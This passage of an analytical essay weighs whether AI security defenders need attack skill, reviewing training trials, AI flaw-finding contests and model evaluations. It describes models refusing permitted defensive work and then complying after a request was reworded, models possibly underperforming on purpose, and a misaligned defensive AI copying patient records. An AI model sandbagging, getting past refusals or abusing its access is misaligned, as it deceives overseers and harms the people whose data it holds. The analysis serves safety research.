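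Customers know less about the coverage of paid threat intelligence than one might expect, and they seem less concerned about it too. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. Poor coverage bothered them less than false alarms, which waste their analysts' time. They also used the vendors' reports to understand attackers and make business decisions. One manager, whose company monitors other firms' networks, valued the reports most because his staff sometimes have to call a client at two in the morning and explain what an alarm means.

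Sharing intelligence can help when a threat is new. Bouwman and Le Pochat, in *Helping hands*, studied a large community that pooled threat data and published a blocklist of harmful internet domains. Existing detection services already knew 58.4% of the domains when the community listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. None of these studies measured how many attacks the intelligence stopped, which the hospital would most like to know before paying for it.

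### Which flaws matter, and who else finds them

Threat intelligence may be more useful for deciding what to repair. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jay Jacobs, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had exploited 5.5% of them.

At that rate, attackers would eventually use about 17 of the 300 flaws that the hospital's scanner reported. Technicians who repair ten flaws a week would need 30 weeks to repair them all, but less than two to repair those 17 if they knew which ones they were. A list of flaws that criminals use would let them identify the 17 without knowing how to exploit them.

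The true share is probably higher than 5.5%, because nobody records every attack. It may also rise if AI makes exploits as cheap to develop as Zhuo and colleagues expect, which would make attackers' past behaviour a poorer guide to what needs repair.

A red team may not find the same flaws an attacker would. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws that suppliers did not know about when the exploits were acquired. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records of flaws in browsers, phones and other widely used software, and estimated the figure at 15% to 20%.

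The gap isn't surprising, because people who report flaws publicly often search the same popular programs with the same tools, while owners of secret exploits have good reason to choose flaws that others will miss. A criminal looking for flaws in the hospital's record software could resemble either group.

If the lower figure is right, repairing one flaw will seldom stop an attack in the following year, because the criminal will probably find another flaw. Schell saw this when new testers kept finding new holes, and it is a reason to prefer designs that remove whole classes of flaws. If the higher figure is right, a supplier's search is worth considerably more. AI may raise the rate, since attackers and defenders who use the same model could well find the same flaws, and that would make it more valuable for defenders to search first.

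### Testing a defence and building one

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues report that strong adaptive testing defeated most of the 12 published AI defences they examined. Their designers presumably thought the defences worked.

The claim that defenders need attackers to test a system is well supported, at least for defences without a proof. A designer whose work has never faced a capable attacker can't easily tell whether it has held because it is good or because of luck. Even the proofs behind WPA2 and CaMeL left gaps that people found by thinking about attacks. It is less clear whether defenders also need attackers to build a system.

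The second half does not follow, because the test didn't vary how much the designers knew about attacks. They may have failed because they knew too little, in which case builders need attack knowledge as well. Or they may have known plenty and chosen an approach that no amount of attack knowledge could have made work.

An experiment could test whether learning to attack a system helps programmers defend it, and whether a red team's report helps. Researchers would ask several hundred teams of programmers to build the hospital's records page from the same rules and the same adversary model. Half the teams, chosen at random, would first learn to attack such pages, while the others would spend the same time learning secure design. Half of each group would then receive a red team's report and have time to make repairs. Attackers who had never seen the pages would then get equal time to break into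 each one, without knowing how its builders had trained. Nurses would also check that they could use the pages, since a team could keep attackers out by showing no records to anyone.

If the teams with attack training still built safer pages after every team had made repairs, that would be good evidence that builders need attack knowledge themselves. If their advantage disappeared after the repairs, it would be enough for someone other than the builders to have that knowledge. Advocates of sound design would expect the teams that studied design to do at least as well from the start.

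Such a study would be expensive. If attackers broke into half the pages in one group, detecting a drop to 30% in another would require about 93 teams in each of the four groups, or 372 in total, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Using AI agents as the builders would cost far less, but it might be impossible to find capable agents that don't already know how to attack.

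## Whether learning to attack makes people better defenders

Universities increasingly teach security students to attack systems as well as protect them. Teachers who do this expect it to produce better defenders, and a few researchers have tested whether it does.

### The argument for teaching attack first

Kranch (2019), writing at the US Military Academy, argues in *Why You Should Start with the Offense* that attack techniques are the best way to teach security, even to people who will only defend. Kranch first compared what attack-based and defence-based teaching cover. Of 116 core concepts, attack-based teaching covered 103 and defence-based teaching covered 110, with 97 in both. Attack-based teaching went deeper into 32 concepts, such as assessing vulnerabilities, and defence-based teaching went deeper into 13, such as monitoring a system and recovering from a break-in.

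Because the coverage is so similar, Kranch's case depends on what else students learn. Tools go out of date within a few years, so he wants students to acquire Schneier's security mindset and the habit of continuing to learn. He thinks attack exercises, which teachers often run as competitions, develop both better than guided procedures and checklists do. If he is right, a course could partly answer Shostack's objection that most engineers have no idea how attackers think.

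But counting topics doesn't measure whether students defend systems better afterwards. Attack-based teaching covers monitoring and recovery less fully, and the hospital's staff would need those topics most on the night of a break-in. Martin Mink had compared the two approaches about ten years before Kranch wrote that no earlier research had done so.

### Two trials of attack training

Mink's German dissertation, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), describes two three-day courses held at RWTH Aachen University in March 2007. Mink sorted the students by prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to an attack course or a defence course without telling them that there were two kinds. Judging by his percentages, the groups had 22 and 21 students. Both groups heard the same lectures, but some of their exercises differed.

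| Topic | Attack course only | Defence course only | Both courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Removing the traces of a break-in | Searching for such traces | Cracking passwords |
| Software | Exploiting race conditions, in which an attacker acts between a program's check and its next step | Finding and correcting errors in source code | Trying out an attack on a memory flaw |
| Networks | Intercepting traffic by impersonating another machine | Detecting programs that intercept traffic | Picking passwords out of traffic |
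| Malicious software | Installing a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) in the system's kernel | Searching for rootkits | Installing a simpler rootkit |
| Web applications | None | None | Attacking a practice website |

For the final test, each student took charge of a company's computer on which Mink had planted 12 flaws and signs of intrusion. Three configuration tasks brought the total to 15 points. The attack group averaged 6.11 points and the defence group 5.70. The p-value was 0.529, so if the two courses worked equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about half of such trials.

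The trial was too small to settle whether either course was better. The 95% confidence intervals that Mink gives for each group imply that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 points in favour of the defence course to 1.7 points in favour of the attack course. If the real advantage were 0.41 points, a trial would need about 430 students in each course to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

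The attack group had a clearer lead on a multiple-choice knowledge test, gaining about 8.6 points out of 41 compared with 5.6 for the defence group. Mink did not test that difference for significance, and the attack course had some accidental advantages. The defence course ran first, and computer crashes shortened its exercises and made the teachers skip some discussions of the solutions. By the time the attack course ran the following week, the teachers had dealt with the worst problems and practised their lectures.

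A more basic limitation is that both groups learned to attack. Mink found it hard to separate the two approaches because administrators use many of the attackers' tools to check their own systems. He couldn't devise a sensible defensive exercise for web applications, so the defence students attacked the practice website too. His trial therefore compares a lot of attack practice with somewhat less, and the hospital can't use it to judge how well a defender with no attack practice would do. Mink's difficulty is some evidence, though, that teaching defence without attack is awkward.

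The attack students may have learned to look for different things. They tended to search for rootkits first, while the defence students started with weak passwords and unnecessary network services. Mink suspects that the attack students were better at judging which dangers were real. At the hospital, finding an intruder already inside would usually be more urgent than changing a weak password, so the order of the search could matter even if both groups found about the same number of problems.

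Mink ran the courses again in 2008, in Mannheim and Aachen. Mink and Greifeneder (2010) likewise report "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach" in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*.

A more recent trial was better at keeping the attacker's perspective out of the comparison group, but it tested a much simpler job. *The Effects of Group Discussion and Role-playing Training* (Chen, Sacré and colleagues, 2024) studied 105 employees of a European university in three groups of 35. The first group had no training. The second analysed real phishing emails and discussed them with colleagues. The third played hackers in teams. Each team spent 40 minutes studying real phishing emails and writing its own, then tried to pick out another team's phishing email from among legitimate ones.

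Between 20 and 50 days after the study began, the university's IT department sent everyone three simulated phishing emails, for a total of 105 per group.

| Group | Clicked on the link | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3 | 18 |
| Discussion | 3 | 47 |
| Playing the hacker | 4 | 47 |

Both kinds of training more than doubled the number of reports, but people who played the hacker reported no more emails than people who only discussed phishing. Fifteen of the role-players said designing a phishing email had been useful, and it may well have taught them something. Too few people clicked for the trial to show whether either kind of training prevents clicks. All the participants also knew tests were coming.

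The comparison between the two trainings is more trustworthy than the comparison with the untrained group. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned one of the trainings to each time slot that attracted at least eight people, but put everyone from the less popular slots in the untrained group. Those people may have differed from the others in ways that affect how they treat email.

Chen and colleagues also cite a more favourable experiment by Zheng and Becker (2023). Employees who learned to adopt a cybercriminal's mindset were nearly three times less susceptible to phishing than employees who received video training. But video training is a weak comparison because people can watch passively. The improvement might have come from active participation, which the discussion group in the later trial also had.

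### Whether the two skills go together

A class at New York University provides evidence on whether the same people are good at both defending and attacking. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos analysed the work of 75 students on an introductory security course in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (2015). In the first week, each student wrote a monitor, a program that controls whether a user may read, overwrite or add to a file. In the second week, the students received everyone's monitors with the source code and wrote programs to attack them.

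Sixty-one of the monitors worked. The students submitted 444 attack files, and the researchers discarded those that did not work properly against the instructor's own monitor, which left 325 files from 68 students. They ran every attack against every monitor, 19,825 trials in all, and gave each student two scores:

attack score = (monitors that at least one of the student's attacks broke) / 61

defence score = (attacking students who failed to break the student's monitor) / 68

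A student whose attacks broke 40 monitors would have an attack score of 0.66. If 17 of the 68 attackers broke her monitor, her defence score would be 0.75. An attack counted as successful if it got past the monitor or made the monitor produce an error, so the attack score partly measures skill at ordinary software testing.

Many monitors kept one shared note of what the user was allowed to do, when they needed a separate note for each file. If the hospital's record software worked this way, a nurse could open a record that she may only read, then open one that she may edit, and the software would let her change both. A student who thought of opening two files at once could break many monitors with a single attack.

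Hooshangi and colleagues found that students who wrote good monitors also wrote good attacks, but that good attackers did not reliably write good monitors. They describe this as a correlation in one direction only. Strictly speaking that is impossible, because if defence scores correlate with attack scores, attack scores correlate with defence scores to exactly the same degree. What can differ is the proportion of each group that has the other skill. If *A* means being a good attacker and *D* means being a good defender, then

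P(*A* given *D*) / P(*D* given *A*) = P(*A*) / P(*D*).

Suppose a class of 60 has 30 good attackers and 10 good defenders, and all 10 good defenders are also good attackers. One in three good attackers would then be a good defender, compared with one in six people in the whole class. Attack skill would be a sign of defensive skill, but not a reliable one.

The lopsided result therefore means good attackers outnumbered good defenders, which the assignment made likely. Attackers could read the source code and submit unlimited attacks, only one of which had to work, while a monitor had to withstand all 68 students. Hooshangi and colleagues plot the two scores against each other but don't give a correlation coefficient, so it is hard to tell how strong the link was.

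They also say that their results do not prove causation. The students who defended and attacked well may simply have been better programmers or worked harder. The monitors that kept separate permissions for each file were also free of simple mistakes elsewhere, which is some evidence for these explanations.

The class is also not evidence that learning to attack fails to improve defence, because the students handed in their monitors before they attacked anything. Some later broke their own monitors, which were mostly poor, but the assignment gave them no chance to repair them. If they had attacked their monitors a week earlier, they might have fixed them, as supporters of attack training would expect.

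### If good defenders are usually good attackers

If, despite these doubts, the pattern in the class holds for defenders generally, it would count against Kranch's advice, because students could become good attackers and still write insecure programs. He could answer that attack lessons are only where a course should start. But a hospital that hired people only for their attack skill would often be disappointed with their defence.

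The same pattern would support the worry about defensive AI. In the invented class, a hospital that hired any of the ten good defenders would also get a good attacker, even if it never asked about attacking. Premise 2 of the argument about AI, that an effective defender will have attack knowledge, could then be true in most cases even if premise 1 is false. The defender wouldn't need attack skill to do the job, but whatever made it good at defence would usually have made it good at attack too.

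Leaving attack out of the lessons might not prevent this. The best defenders in the New York class had written their monitors before anyone asked them to attack, and they attacked well a week later. But some of them may have already had experience attacking, and all of them had just read the whole class's code.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI models. If general ability explains why the two skills went together in students, the link could be just as strong in models, since a model that reasons better about code should improve at both. But developers control what a model practises far more closely than teachers control what students practise, and might be able to train one skill much further than the other. A model can also repeat an exercise many thousands of times, so the effects of a three-day course on students are weak evidence of how training would affect a model. Kranch's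 argument about motivation doesn't obviously apply either, because a model doesn't need to enjoy its exercises to keep doing them.

The skills are also harder to measure in models. Refusals can hide a model's attack skill. Capable models also usually have some of that skill already, so a comparison between trained and untrained models would have the same problem as Mink's, in that both groups know how to attack.

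Developers could get around much of this by experimenting on copies of a single model. They would give three copies equal amounts of extra practice, one in attack, one in defence and one in ordinary programming. They would test each copy at both attack and defence before and after the training, on systems it had never seen and with its refusals switched off. They would repeat the training several times to allow for chance. The copies would start out identical, so differences in talent could not explain the results as they could in the New York class.

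If practising attack improved a copy's defence more than practising defence did, Kranch's advice would be right for AI. The attack score of the copy that practised defence would matter more for safety. If that score rose by more than the score of the copy that only practised programming, training a defender would also mean training an attacker. If it rose no more than that, developers could improve a model's defence without making it a more capable attacker than ordinary training would.

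## Whether an AI model can defend well without being able to attack

Until a developer runs such an experiment, the best evidence comes from AI models that already do defensive work. It covers finding and repairing flaws much more fully than catching intruders, so it makes sense to consider each task separately.

Attack skill has two parts, finding flaws and building attacks, and defenders use them differently. The table rates a skill as needed if the task fails without it, helpful if it improves the result, and idle if it makes little difference. The ratings are judgements, and those for detection and response rest on the least evidence.

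| Task | Skill at finding flaws | Skill at building attacks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Needed | Idle | A model that could hardly ever build an exploit found many real flaws |
| Confirming them | Helpful | Helpful | Setting off a flaw proves it is real, and usually takes less than a full exploit |
| Ranking them | Idle | Helpful | Several minor flaws can add up to one serious attack |
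| Patching | Helpful | Mostly idle | The hard part is repairing the code without breaking it |
| Detecting intruders | Idle | Helpful | Normal activity is a good guide, but an attacker may imitate it |
| Responding | Helpful | Helpful | Staff must work out how the intruder got in and what the intruder left behind |
| Rewriting code safely | Idle | Idle | The language or the proof rules out the flaws |

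### Finding flaws and confirming them

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested AI on the first, second and fourth of these tasks. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), it was the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Together, the systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first announced 77% and 61% because it thought it had planted 70 flaws. The figures combine all seven teams' results, so a hospital that bought any one of the systems should expect lower rates.

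The contest rewarded proof that a flaw was real but did not always require it. A proof was an input that set off the flaw, such as the 500-character surname that crashes the hospital's program, and the teams did not have to take control of anything. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* describes a step between finding and patching each flaw, which was to check that a hacker could use it. But the results in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* count a proof and a patch as separate successes. The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and patched 11 of them, three without a proof. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), by the company whose system came second, reports that the finalists took quite different levels of risk in what they submitted.

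An older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, provides better evidence that finding flaws doesn't require skill at building attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs from its tests of this model, all of them real. But when the researchers asked it to turn flaws it had found in Firefox into exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times on the same task.

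All 112 reports were right partly because the flaws were memory errors, which a tool can confirm. Anthropic's researchers run each program with a tool that stops it at the first invalid memory access. If the program stops, the flaw is real, so the model only needs to find an input that makes it stop. No such tool exists for the hospital's missing check, because showing a nurse the wrong record looks like normal operation. To confirm that flaw, a model has to know the hospital's rule and then break it by requesting another patient's record. Confirming a flaw like this is almost the same as attacking the system, though neither takes much skill.

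The internet company Cloudflare, a Glasswing member, used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code collections. It found that asking one agent to look for flaws in a whole collection covered very little of it, so it divided the work into eight stages, which Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes:

1. Agents read the code and write a guide to its structure, including where outsiders' data enters.
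2. About fifty agents at a time each look for one kind of flaw in one place. They can write and run code to test their suspicions.
3. A separate agent, which cannot report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding.
4. Agents search again wherever the first search was thin.
5. The system merges findings that have the same cause.
6. For each flaw in shared code, agents check every program that uses the code to see whether an outsider's data can reach the flaw.
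7. Where it can, the system starts new searches in those programs.
8. An agent writes a report in a fixed format.

A search of the hospital's record software would start with a guide showing that requests from the wards reach the records through the web page. One agent might then look only for missing permission checks in the code behind that page.

Working proofs helped Cloudflare most when its staff had to decide which findings to believe. Models tend to report flaws whether or not the code has any, with phrases such as "could in theory", and somebody has to check each report. Mythos Preview often wrote a program to trigger the suspected flaw, ran it, and revised its idea if nothing happened. Staff then spent far less time deciding whether a flaw was real. Cloudflare doesn't give the number of false reports with and without proofs, so it is hard to tell how much they helped. The agent in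 the third stage also removed many false reports by rereading the code.

Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same stages. The models found a fair number of the same flaws but fell short when they had to combine several into one attack. This fits the results from Opus 4.6, which was good at finding flaws but could do little to exploit them.

### A single flaw in curl

The maintainers of curl had less reason to be impressed by Mythos Preview. curl is a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have someone with access to Mythos Preview scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report arrived on 6 May 2026 and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of review, curl's security team judged that only one was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. The team decided that three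 others were false alarms about behaviour the documentation already described, and that one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mostly marketing.

Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 repairs in curl, including fixes for perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He points out that those tools had the easier flaws to find, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview. According to the scan's own report, curl also closes off whole classes of flaws by setting limits on sizes and numbers throughout its code. The scan found no memory flaws.

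But curl still had vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), written a few weeks after the scan, describes more than one security report a day, most of them detailed and of higher quality than ever before. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities for its next release. In a later post, Stenberg put the number confirmed in 2026 at 81. Most of those must have come after the scan, since in May he expected about 30 by the middle of the year. Many of the people who reported them used AI.

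The curl scan suggests that the model most skilled at building attacks had no obvious advantage in finding flaws. One scan of one program is limited evidence, but the result agrees with Cloudflare's. It doesn't show that AI finds few flaws in good software. Stenberg himself thinks AI tools are much better at finding flaws than older tools, and that a project which doesn't use them leaves flaws for attackers to find.

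### Ranking and patching

Attack skill seems more useful for deciding which flaws matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collected reports from Glasswing members, says Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them choose which minor flaws to repair. A model that can't build attacks could easily give the hospital's old account and missed update low priority.

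Mythos Preview's severity ratings for individual flaws are already close to those of human experts. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors check 198 of the model's reports. The contractors gave the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. The study doesn't include a model with less attack skill, so some or all of this accuracy might come from general knowledge of software rather than skill at attacking.

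Patching depends much more on knowing what the code is supposed to do. Cloudflare let Mythos Preview write some of its own patches, and a few removed the flaw but broke something else that depended on the code. More skill at attacking would not have prevented this. Endor Labs, which sells security products, designed a test of whether models could repair flaws in real programs without breaking them. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, produced working code in 59.8% of cases but passed the security tests in only 19.0%, a middling result for a model whose scores on attack tests are among the best. Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered these scores, since The Hacker News (2026) reports that flagged security requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

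Andrew Carney, who ran the AI Cyber Challenge for DARPA, saw signs that finding a flaw helps a system patch it where other methods of generating code struggle. That is plausible, because a system that has triggered a flaw can try the same input again after the repair. But a different system can supply that input, so the one writing the patch doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Finding a flaw also doesn't always lead to a patch. The teams found six unplanted flaws in C programs and patched none of them, while they patched 11 of the 12 they found in Java programs.

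In the first weeks of Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. Even a model that was good at patching but poor at attacking would therefore have many flaws to fix.

### Intruders and new code

There is less evidence about detecting intruders. If AI attackers behave like ordinary users, as Zhuo and colleagues expect, a guard that could imagine such attacks would have an advantage. Cloudflare, in a later post, is less pessimistic. It expects attackers using a model like Mythos to still go through the usual stages of an intrusion, only faster and against more targets. When a system is well defended, the model has to probe and adapt, and often makes more noise than a careful human would. A guard that knows what the hospital's nurses normally do should notice much of that noise without any attack skill. Neither source measures how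 often such a guard would succeed.

Responding to an intruder probably takes a little of both parts of attack skill. If the intruder left a program on the server, an agent has to work out what it does, and anyone who can take such a program apart has much of the skill needed to write one. Finding the flaw that let the intruder in is the same work as finding any other flaw, but easier because the agent knows one exists. But the most urgent decisions depend on situational knowledge.

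Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language needs neither skill, though it removes only some flaws. Stenberg estimates that a language such as Rust would probably have prevented 14 of curl's 81 flaws, or about 17%. That is well below the share of Android's flaws that Google once found to be memory flaws, perhaps because curl's programmers had already guarded against many of these. Programs written in safe languages can also contain unsafe code. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, written in a memory-safe language, where the code dealt directly with the hardware. It could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. A team that rewrites its software would benefit from having someone search the remaining unsafe code for flaws.

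### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Mythos Preview suggests that it would be difficult to train a model that patches and rewrites code well but attacks badly, even if patching and rewriting need little attack skill. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit flaws. They attribute this skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say that the improvements that make the model better at patching also make it better at exploiting.

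Outsiders can't check this, and "not explicitly" means the training data could still include a good deal of security material. But Opus 4.6's record supports the claim indirectly. That model was presumably trained on much the same published accounts of exploits as its successor, yet it hardly ever produced an exploit. Training on these accounts was evidently not enough, and something else had to improve.

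Anthropic makes a similar claim about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, the company says it did not deliberately train the model on security tasks. It then compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8, with safeguards switched off for all three.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
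| Open-source programs: share in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Planned attacks in several stages: share completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but took over fewer than a third as many programs. A model can therefore be good at finding flaws without being equally good at exploiting them, at least to some extent. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as a deliberate result of not training Opus 5 on attacks. That may be so, but Mythos 5 could also be more capable overall, and a small difference in capability may show up mainly in building exploits because that may be the harder task. Opus 5 is also far better at building attacks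 than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic says it didn't train Opus 5 to do this.

The gap may also matter less to the hospital. Most hospitals have weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and a model that is poor at developing new exploits could still use these to break in. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks with these weaknesses, and it performed about as well as Mythos 5. It took over one company network completely in eight out of ten attempts. On a second network, which had antivirus software and other basic protections but nobody responding to the attack, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model.

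### Trying to take the skill out

Anthropic tried a more direct approach with Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after announcing Glasswing. According to ITPro, the company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them while leaving the model's other capabilities alone.

The published results show little effect. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, according to *The two red bars*, a blog post based on Anthropic's chart. The 0.7-point drop could easily be chance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card, also judged the two models similar in security skill.

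However, a flat score might be a success. Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on only two of the 11 tests in the chart, so its security skill may have stood still while it improved at most other things. If attack skill normally rises with general ability, as Carlini and colleagues believe, then something held it back. But the other score that fell was for web search, which dropped by 4.4 points, and Anthropic had no evident reason to want that, so the lower security score may not have been intended either.

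CyberGym is also a poor test of whether Anthropic's training reduced the model's ability to attack more than its ability to defend. Attackers reproduce a known flaw before building an exploit, but defenders also do it to confirm a report or check a patch. If the training had halved the score, it might have made the model a worse defender too. Measuring the difference would require separate scores for attack and for patching or detection, before and after the training.

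Researchers have had clearer success in biology, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out documents related to biological threats and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on what remained. The models knew much less about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted relearning the material when trained on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, far more than models could withstand when developers had tried to remove the knowledge after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

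This may not work as well for software. Much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular facts learned in laboratories, such as which change to a virus has which effect, and a model can't easily deduce them. A software flaw is in the code, so a model that understands the code has everything it needs to find the flaw, much as Zhuo and colleagues argue.

Filtering would also be harder to do without harming defence. Programmers learn what to repair from public notices of vulnerabilities, and a good patch often comes with an explanation of what an attacker could have done. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would remove most of what a model could learn about patching. The one weakness of the biology models would be serious here, because a defensive agent's prompt constantly includes code, threat reports and intruders' software.

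Filtering might work better for the second part of attack skill. Taking control of a program through a memory flaw involves specialised methods developed over decades, and relatively few documents explain them in detail. A model that had never seen those documents might be able to find and repair memory flaws but still be slow to exploit them. Opus 4.6 has this combination of abilities, though Anthropic didn't produce it by filtering. A later model with better general reasoning might reinvent the methods, since it apparently needs no special training to use them.

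### Being unable and refusing

Most of what companies call reducing a model's cyber risk doesn't make it less able to attack. A model that is unable to attack fails even when it tries its best and has help, while a model that refuses could succeed but declines or is stopped by a filter. The two look alike to hospital staff who ask for an exploit, because neither model gives them one.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Opus 5 has the same type of safeguards. A *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which decides whether to block them. Anthropic lets any user of Opus 5 search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled software, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This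 rule would put the hospital at a disadvantage, because it bought its record software in compiled form. Without an exemption, the hospital's AI could not search the software for flaws, while the supplier's could. As Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the rule favours companies that share only compiled software.

Refusals can also leave a defender without help in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz understands from press reports that its staff tried to respond with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and he was surprised that they had not applied for an exemption from its filter. A model that was truly unable to attack would not have needed that filter, and might have helped with the parts of the response it could handle without refusing.

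A model's own refusals are also unreliable. The version of Mythos Preview that Cloudflare used lacked the extra filters of public models, but it still sometimes refused requests. It refused to look for flaws in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case it found and confirmed several serious memory flaws, then refused to write a demonstration exploit until someone reworded the request. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals can't serve as a complete safety boundary. They protect even less against misalignment, because they depend on the same training that is supposed to give the model its aims.

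A developer can find out which kind of model it has by removing one obstacle at a time. It first switches off the outside filters and asks for an attack. If the model refuses, the developer trains a copy to stop refusing and asks again. If the copy tries and fails, the developer gives it good tools, several attempts and some further training on attacks. A model that still fails is unable to attack in a fairly strong sense, and the amount of further training it would need to succeed measures how strong. The biology researchers tested their filtered models in roughly this way. Developers of commercial models usually report the first step, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, but a good score with the filters off shows only that the model has the skill.

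A poor score is harder to interpret, because a model might fail on purpose. Anthropic found no instances of this when it monitored Opus 5, but it also found that the model sometimes recognised when it was being tested.

### Defence plotted against attack skill

Comparing models that differ in attack skill and in as little else as possible would settle the question. The models on sale differ in too many other ways. Mythos 5 attacks better than Opus 4.8, and if it also patches better, that could be because it is better at nearly everything.

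A developer could instead extend the experiment with three copies of one model to more versions, some trained on filtered data and some with extra practice at attacking. Under the same test conditions, it would measure each version's attack skill, *a*, its general programming ability, *g*, and its score on one defensive task, *d*. Across the versions it would then estimate

*d* = *α* + *βa* + *γg*,

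where *β* is the number of points by which defence improves for each point of attack skill, among versions that program equally well.

Suppose five versions have the same programming ability and get the following scores, which are invented.

| Attack skill | 5 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 61 | 62 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| Ranking flaws | 44 | 51 | 60 | 68 | 77 |
| Confirming flaws | 18 | 22 | 65 | 67 | 68 |

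For patching, *β* is about 0.02, so attack skill makes almost no difference. For ranking flaws, it is about 0.44, so attack skill helps throughout, and a buyer would have to decide how much danger to accept for a better ranking. Confirming flaws doesn't fit a straight line well, because the task fails below a threshold of attack skill somewhere between 20 and 40 and gains almost nothing above it. With results like these, the hospital could have its patches written by the version that scores 5, and the supplier could confirm flaws with the version that scores 40. They would need the version that scores 80 only to rank flaws.

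If the developer could not produce such versions because every attempt to lower *a* also lowered *g*, premise 2 would hold for AI in practice, regardless of what a defender needs in principle.

The experiment would be expensive. Models with 6.9 billion parameters, like those in the biology study, are probably too weak to find serious flaws in well-tested software, and filtering means training each version from scratch. Only a few companies can do that with a model as capable as Opus 5. Those companies already measure attack skill in detail before each release, but they would still need equally careful tests of patching, detection and response.

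## Whether attack knowledge makes a misaligned defender more dangerous

A capable AI model in 2026 usually knows how to attack systems, whatever job a developer gives it. Premise 3 of the argument about AI is that a misaligned model with this knowledge is more dangerous than one without it. But a misaligned guard at the hospital could copy every patient record under its own account without knowing how to attack anything.

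### Disposition, knowledge and access

The danger from a guard depends on its *disposition*, meaning how inclined it is to do things its developers and users don't want. It also depends on its *knowledge* of how to do them and on its *access*, meaning the accounts, permissions and connections it can use. Let *p* be the chance that the guard tries something harmful, *s* the chance that it succeeds if it tries, and *H* the harm if it succeeds. The expected harm is then

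*p* × *s* × *H*.

The guard's disposition determines *p*, and its knowledge and access determine *s* and *H*. In these terms, Premise 3 is that more attack knowledge raises *s* or *H*. If attack skill let the guard empty the records of all 40 hospitals that use the software instead of one, *H* would be 40 times larger. Developers would then have to make *p* 40 times smaller to keep the expected harm the same.

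Defensive work adds very different amounts to each part.

| Part of the danger | What the guard gains from its job | What it probably has already |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Perhaps a reason to hide failures | Whatever aims its training produced |
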